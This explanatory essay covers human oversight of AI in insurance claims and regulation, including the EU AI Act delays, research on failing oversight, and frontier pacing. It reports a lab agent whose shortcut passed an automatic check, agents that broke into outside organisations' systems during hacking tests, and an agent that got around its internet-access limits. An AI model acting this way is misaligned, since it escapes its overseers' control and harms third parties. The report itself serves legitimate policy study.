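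Some insurers have prepared to exclude AI losses. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Because these exclusions are optional, they don't show how many firms have lost cover.

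An insurance exclusion for AI could make a firm more careful, because it would have to pay for its own AI's mistakes. But nobody outside the firm would then measure how well its staff check the AI, and if the firm couldn't afford the damages, the people harmed would go without compensation.

### What a tax does to checking

The table below shows the insurer's cost per claim under different policies, with the cheapest option in each row in bold. As in the earlier example, one unchecked AI decision in a thousand is wrong, and the insurer bears $2,000 of the $100,000 harm unless otherwise noted in the table. Handlers are assumed to make no mistakes when they settle claims by hand.

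| Policy | By hand | AI with a check | AI without a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | $7 | **$3** |
| $5 tax per automated claim | $10 | $12 | **$8** |
| $8 tax per automated claim | **$10** | $15 | $11 |
| Insurer pays for all the harm | $10 | **$7** | $101 |

The tax adds the same amount whether or not anyone checks the AI's work, so skipping the check always saves the insurer $4. A high enough tax stops unchecked letters, but only because the insurer stops using AI. This protects the handlers' jobs and keeps them in practice, but it costs $3 more per claim than AI with a proper check. If the tax applied only to letters that no person had approved, the insurer could avoid it by having handlers approve drafts without reading them.

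Full liability would make the insurer check its letters, but it wouldn't save all the jobs. A handler takes 20 minutes to settle a claim by hand and 12 to check a draft, so the insurer would still need 40% fewer handlers for the same number of claims. Liability also wouldn't make the insurer count the sales other firms lose because of those layoffs.

Faivre and Cen argue that taxing AI could still help oversight by paying for audits and enforcement, which governments often struggle to fund. Lower taxes on wages would also make checking cheaper. Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that the best effective tax rate on labour in the United States would be 18 per cent. If the rate fell to that from 25.5 per cent and handlers' take-home pay stayed the same, a $6 check would cost about $5.45. The insurer would then have its letters checked only if each wrong one cost it more than $5,450. It bears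 only $2,000 of the harm, so it would still send them unchecked.

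## Rules that require oversight, training or slower rollout

If wrong letters cost the insurer too little for it to check them voluntarily, a law could require it to check them. But an inspector, like the insurer's managers, could see only that a handler approved a letter, not whether she read it. Most rules therefore require something an inspector can see, such as a named overseer, a training course or an audit report, though these may not lead to careful checking.

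### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act gives separate duties to the company that makes a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that a person can oversee it. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and overrule or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system and to keep its logs.

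Neither article limits how many cases one person may oversee or sets a minimum number of errors she must catch. The duties also apply only to uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance. Home insurance claims are not on the list, so the insurer could send out every refusal unread without breaching either article, although EU data protection law does restrict significant decisions that a machine makes alone.

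Article 4 applies to every firm that makes or uses AI, including the insurer. It originally required these firms to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks.

### The duties arrive late

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties before they had begun. The dates changed as follows.

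| Duty | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of stand-alone high-risk AI | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight of high-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI literacy | February 2025 | Already in force, but weaker since July 2026 |

Stand-alone systems include those used in employment, education and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

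The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and its main oversight duties will start more than six years later, which fits the claim that law lags behind deployment. The reasons given for the delay fit that claim less well. The regulation lists delays in the technical standards firms would use to show compliance, delays in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules, and higher compliance costs than expected. Lawmakers had recognized the problem and written rules for it, but the institutions needed to apply them took longer to build. Commercial pressure may have contributed, since firms gain from lower compliance costs, but the official reasons can't show how much.

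The EU can also act quickly. The same regulation bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, little more than a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus.

The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start once the standards were ready, but lawmakers chose fixed dates, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. With fixed dates, slow work on the standards can't keep delaying the duties, but the duties may start before the standards are ready.

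The delay matters more because of an exemption for older systems. If a company sells the first copy of a CV-screening system in November 2027, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 has to comply from the start. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline. Systems may not keep the exemption for long, because companies update them often, but that depends on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

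The final text weakened the AI literacy duty but did not remove it. The Commission had proposed replacing the duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. Firms must now "take measures to support" their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The stated reason for weakening the duty was the burden on smaller firms. The insurer could probably comply by running a sensible course, without testing whether its handlers had learned anything.

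### When an overseer makes a bad system acceptable

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such rules can do harm even when organisations obey them. Green reviewed 41 policies from around the world, including laws and guidance documents. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, some stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and others called for "meaningful" human involvement.

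A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy, because an agency can have someone approve each decision without reading it. Giving officials real discretion doesn't solve the problem if they use it badly. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges have often overruled software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which put more people in jail. None of the policies that called for meaningful oversight defined it precisely enough to tell whether a particular arrangement qualified.

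Green also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a system that nobody should be using. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court had doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green points out that this is contradictory, because if the program never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, the court's doubts about it still matter.

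People who oversee a system can also be blamed for its mistakes. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. So did the police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Green's evidence is older than today's language models, and much of it comes from courts and policing. It is hard to tell when a judge's override is a mistake, because the judge may be weighing things the software leaves out. Green also cites a contrary case, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's errors. The evidence therefore shows that a legislature shouldn't assume people can supervise an algorithm, though it doesn't show that they never can.

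### Supervising agents

AI agents are harder to supervise because they choose their own steps. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes a biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

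An overseer who checked only the answer would have missed this error, but checking every step takes a long time. In another study that Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log ran to 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, an overseer would need half an hour just to read it.

Passi and Singh argue that an overseer needs to know what the agent can and can't do, see what it is doing, control what it may do, and be able to step in while it can still help. Companies tend to provide a pause button or a request for approval, because these are easier to build than a clear account of what the agent has done. But an overseer who can't tell when to press a pause button gets little use from it, and may become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure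 they were in no position to prevent.

Better displays can help people spot errors. One of the biologists plotted the positions of a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate as it walks. If the lines didn't alternate, he knew at a glance that something had gone wrong. An insurer could similarly show each reason for refusal beside the policy clause it relies on. But the biologist warned that an agent could attach every label to the wrong video frame and still produce a plausible plot.

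Passi and Singh want employers to give overseers time, training and the authority to halt an agent. They also want employers to insist on access to the agent's records when something goes wrong. Their case studies come from one laboratory, so they can't show how often agents fail this way. The experts there found the errors when they had enough time. An AI agent that follows the same few steps for every insurance claim may also be easier to check than one doing research.

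### Testing the overseers too

If oversight often fails, it could be tested before anyone relies on it. Green proposes requiring public agencies to show that staff can oversee an algorithm before using it for important decisions. Researchers would first run quick experiments with members of the public, then test the professionals who would use the system. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it.

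An insurer could do this testing on old claims whose correct outcome it knows. It could compare the accuracy of handlers working without AI, handlers working with AI, and the AI alone. If the handlers did worse with AI than without it, the insurer shouldn't give it to them. If the AI alone did best, a handler's approval would add cost without adding safety. Green would accept mostly automated decisions where an algorithm is trustworthy and a case needs little individual judgement.

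A test before launch can't show how handlers will behave two years later, so Green also wants agencies to track overrides. But the number of overrides alone is misleading. Under some European guidance, regulators should treat a system's decisions as solely automated if people agree with it too often. Suppose three handlers each review 1,000 drafts, of which 10 are wrong.

| Handler | Drafts overridden | Errors corrected | Correct drafts spoiled | Wrong letters sent |
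|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Checks carefully | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides 5% to look attentive | 50 | 2 | 48 | 56 |

A regulator that demanded more overrides would prefer the third handler, who does far more harm than the one who approves everything. The insurer therefore has to check whether at least a random sample of the overrides were right, and look for errors in the drafts that nobody overrode.

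A limit on cases per reviewer is easier to enforce. If a proper check takes twelve minutes, one handler can check 40 drafts in an eight-hour day, so 1,000 drafts a day need 25 handlers instead of ten. At $30 an hour, the extra fifteen would cost $3,600 a day, or $3.60 a claim. The limit would give handlers time to check carefully but wouldn't guarantee that they did. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had about twelve minutes a case and still followed wrong advice.

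### Keeping people in practice

AI literacy is different from professional skill. A claims handler could understand automation bias and still not know how the flood exclusion works. Aviation regulators have tried to protect professional skill for longer than most other regulators.

In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allowed, because constant use of automatic systems doesn't maintain their manual skills. In November 2022, it published broader guidance that also covers monitoring the aircraft's path and managing its automation. Airlines aren't legally required to follow either document.

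It is hard to tell whether the 2013 advice worked. In 2016, the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that the FAA was poorly placed to know how often airline pilots flew by hand. The advice may also have focused on the wrong skill, since the pilots tested by Casner and colleagues had retained their hand-flying skills better than their thinking skills. The 2022 guidance is wider in scope and seems better suited to that problem, but this doesn't show that it works.

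In medicine, Pedersen and colleagues report that the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has similarly published a curriculum for using AI safely in examinations such as colonoscopy. Their Norwegian trial did not test the curriculum. The doctors had some standard training on the AI before they started and showed no clear loss of skill afterwards, but without an untrained group for comparison, we can't attribute that to the training.

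Regular practice without AI would be cheap for an insurer. Suppose one that settles 1,000 claims a day had to settle 5 per cent of them, or 50, without AI, and each took 20 minutes by hand instead of the 12 needed to check an AI draft. The extra work would take less than seven hours a day and cost about $200, or 20 cents a claim averaged over all 1,000. It would also let managers regularly measure what their handlers can do alone. Nobody knows whether 5 per cent is enough, and a handler might need much more practice on flood claims than on burst pipes. But the low cost makes this one of the easier rules to justify trying.

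### Rules about workers

Labour laws can also affect oversight, although most have other aims. In September 2026, California banned employers from leaving the decision to fire someone entirely to AI. This protects a handler if software rates her as too slow. It doesn't stop the insurer from dismissing half its handlers because AI now writes the letters, as long as a person makes that decision. A manager could also approve the software's list of names without looking into any of them, a weakness Green found in other bans on solely automated decisions.

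In November 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies to report to the Department of Labor any layoffs caused by AI and any jobs left unfilled because of it. Including unfilled jobs is sensible because much of the change so far has come from slower hiring. But companies would have to judge for themselves whether AI was the cause, and they may have reasons to exaggerate or hide its role. The reports also wouldn't show whether the workers who were laid off had been checking the AI's work.

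Workers may be the first to know that checking has become impossible. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, employers have to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. This duty doesn't give workers a right to refuse the system, and the EU has postponed it along with the other high-risk duties. German law goes further by giving works councils, which employees elect, a say over technology that can monitor staff. Since 2021, the councils have also been able to call in an expert at the employer's expense when they need to assess AI.

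Consultation helps oversight only if workers use it for that purpose. Claims handlers who check a hundred AI drafts a day have a good reason to ask for fewer, which would also serve claimants. But if the AI made fewer mistakes than the handlers did, they might resist a change that would help claimants.

### Starting small and letting outsiders look

A firm can also introduce AI in stages and expand only if the results are good. The insurer might begin with 10 per cent of its claims, or 100 a day, and have handlers check every letter. Over 30 working days they would check 3,000 letters, which would cost $18,000 at $6 a check. If one letter in a thousand were wrong, careful handlers would have only a 5 per cent chance of finding no errors in that many. So if they found none, the insurer could be fairly confident that the true error rate was below one in a thousand.

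The insurer would have to repeat at least part of the trial when it changed its policies or updated the AI. A trial of a few weeks also can't show whether skills fade over several years, so the insurer would have to keep testing its handlers as it expanded.

Outside auditors can help when the firm running the trial also profits from a good result. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. An auditor who can see test results and incident records may catch problems a firm would rather not report, and the FAA needed someone to do this at Boeing. But if the firm chooses and pays the auditor, it may choose a lenient one. And an audit of the company that develops an AI model probably won't cover whether an insurer gives its handlers time to check the letters the model writes.

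### Proposals to slow the most capable systems

In 2026, the debate about pace shifted from offices using AI to the companies developing the most advanced systems. An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in July, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

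Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so no court can enforce it. Companies can also change voluntary commitments when competition gets harder. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

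Some companies have nevertheless paused some training or testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while being tested for hacking ability. OpenAI then stopped some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It halted hacking tests run with outsiders and suspended some riskier training for several weeks.

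OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent got around the limits on its internet access. The company said it would stop other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters also reported that OpenAI had shelved a model it had planned to release in October, and that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

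Delaying a product is expensive, so these pauses are some evidence that commercial pressure does not always override safety concerns. However, both companies acted only after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and each decided for itself when it was safe to continue. The pauses also applied to the newest models, so an insurer could go on using last year's model to write letters with no more checking than before.

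### The case against slowing down

Delaying AI can also do harm, as the figures for driverless taxis and breast screening suggest. A rule that slowed all AI equally would hold back these uses along with careless ones, so any rule that slows deployment should exempt systems backed by strong evidence.

Another objection is that a company or country that slows down alone may fall behind. President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that his company had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Competition makes a voluntary pause harder to sustain, for the same reason that firms in Falk and Tsoukalas's model can't easily agree to automate less. The objection is weaker against rules on how firms use AI within a country.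 A requirement to check refusal letters, for example, would apply to every home insurer that sells policies there, including foreign ones.

Rules also cost small firms more in proportion to their size, an argument the European Union used when it weakened the literacy duty. A very small business may well not need a formal oversight plan. But headcount is a poor guide to risk, because a small firm with AI can now send as many letters as a large one. It would make more sense to base the threshold on how many people a system affects and how badly a mistake could hurt them.

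The most practical objection to a slower rollout is that it doesn't add staff who can check the AI's work. Suppose an insurer sends 1,000 AI letters a day and has enough handlers to check 400. If it froze the number of letters and expanded its checking by 10 per cent a year, it would take almost ten years to catch up. If it hired fifteen more handlers and trained them properly, it might catch up in one or two. A freeze would stop the gap from growing, but the insurer would still have to pay for the training.
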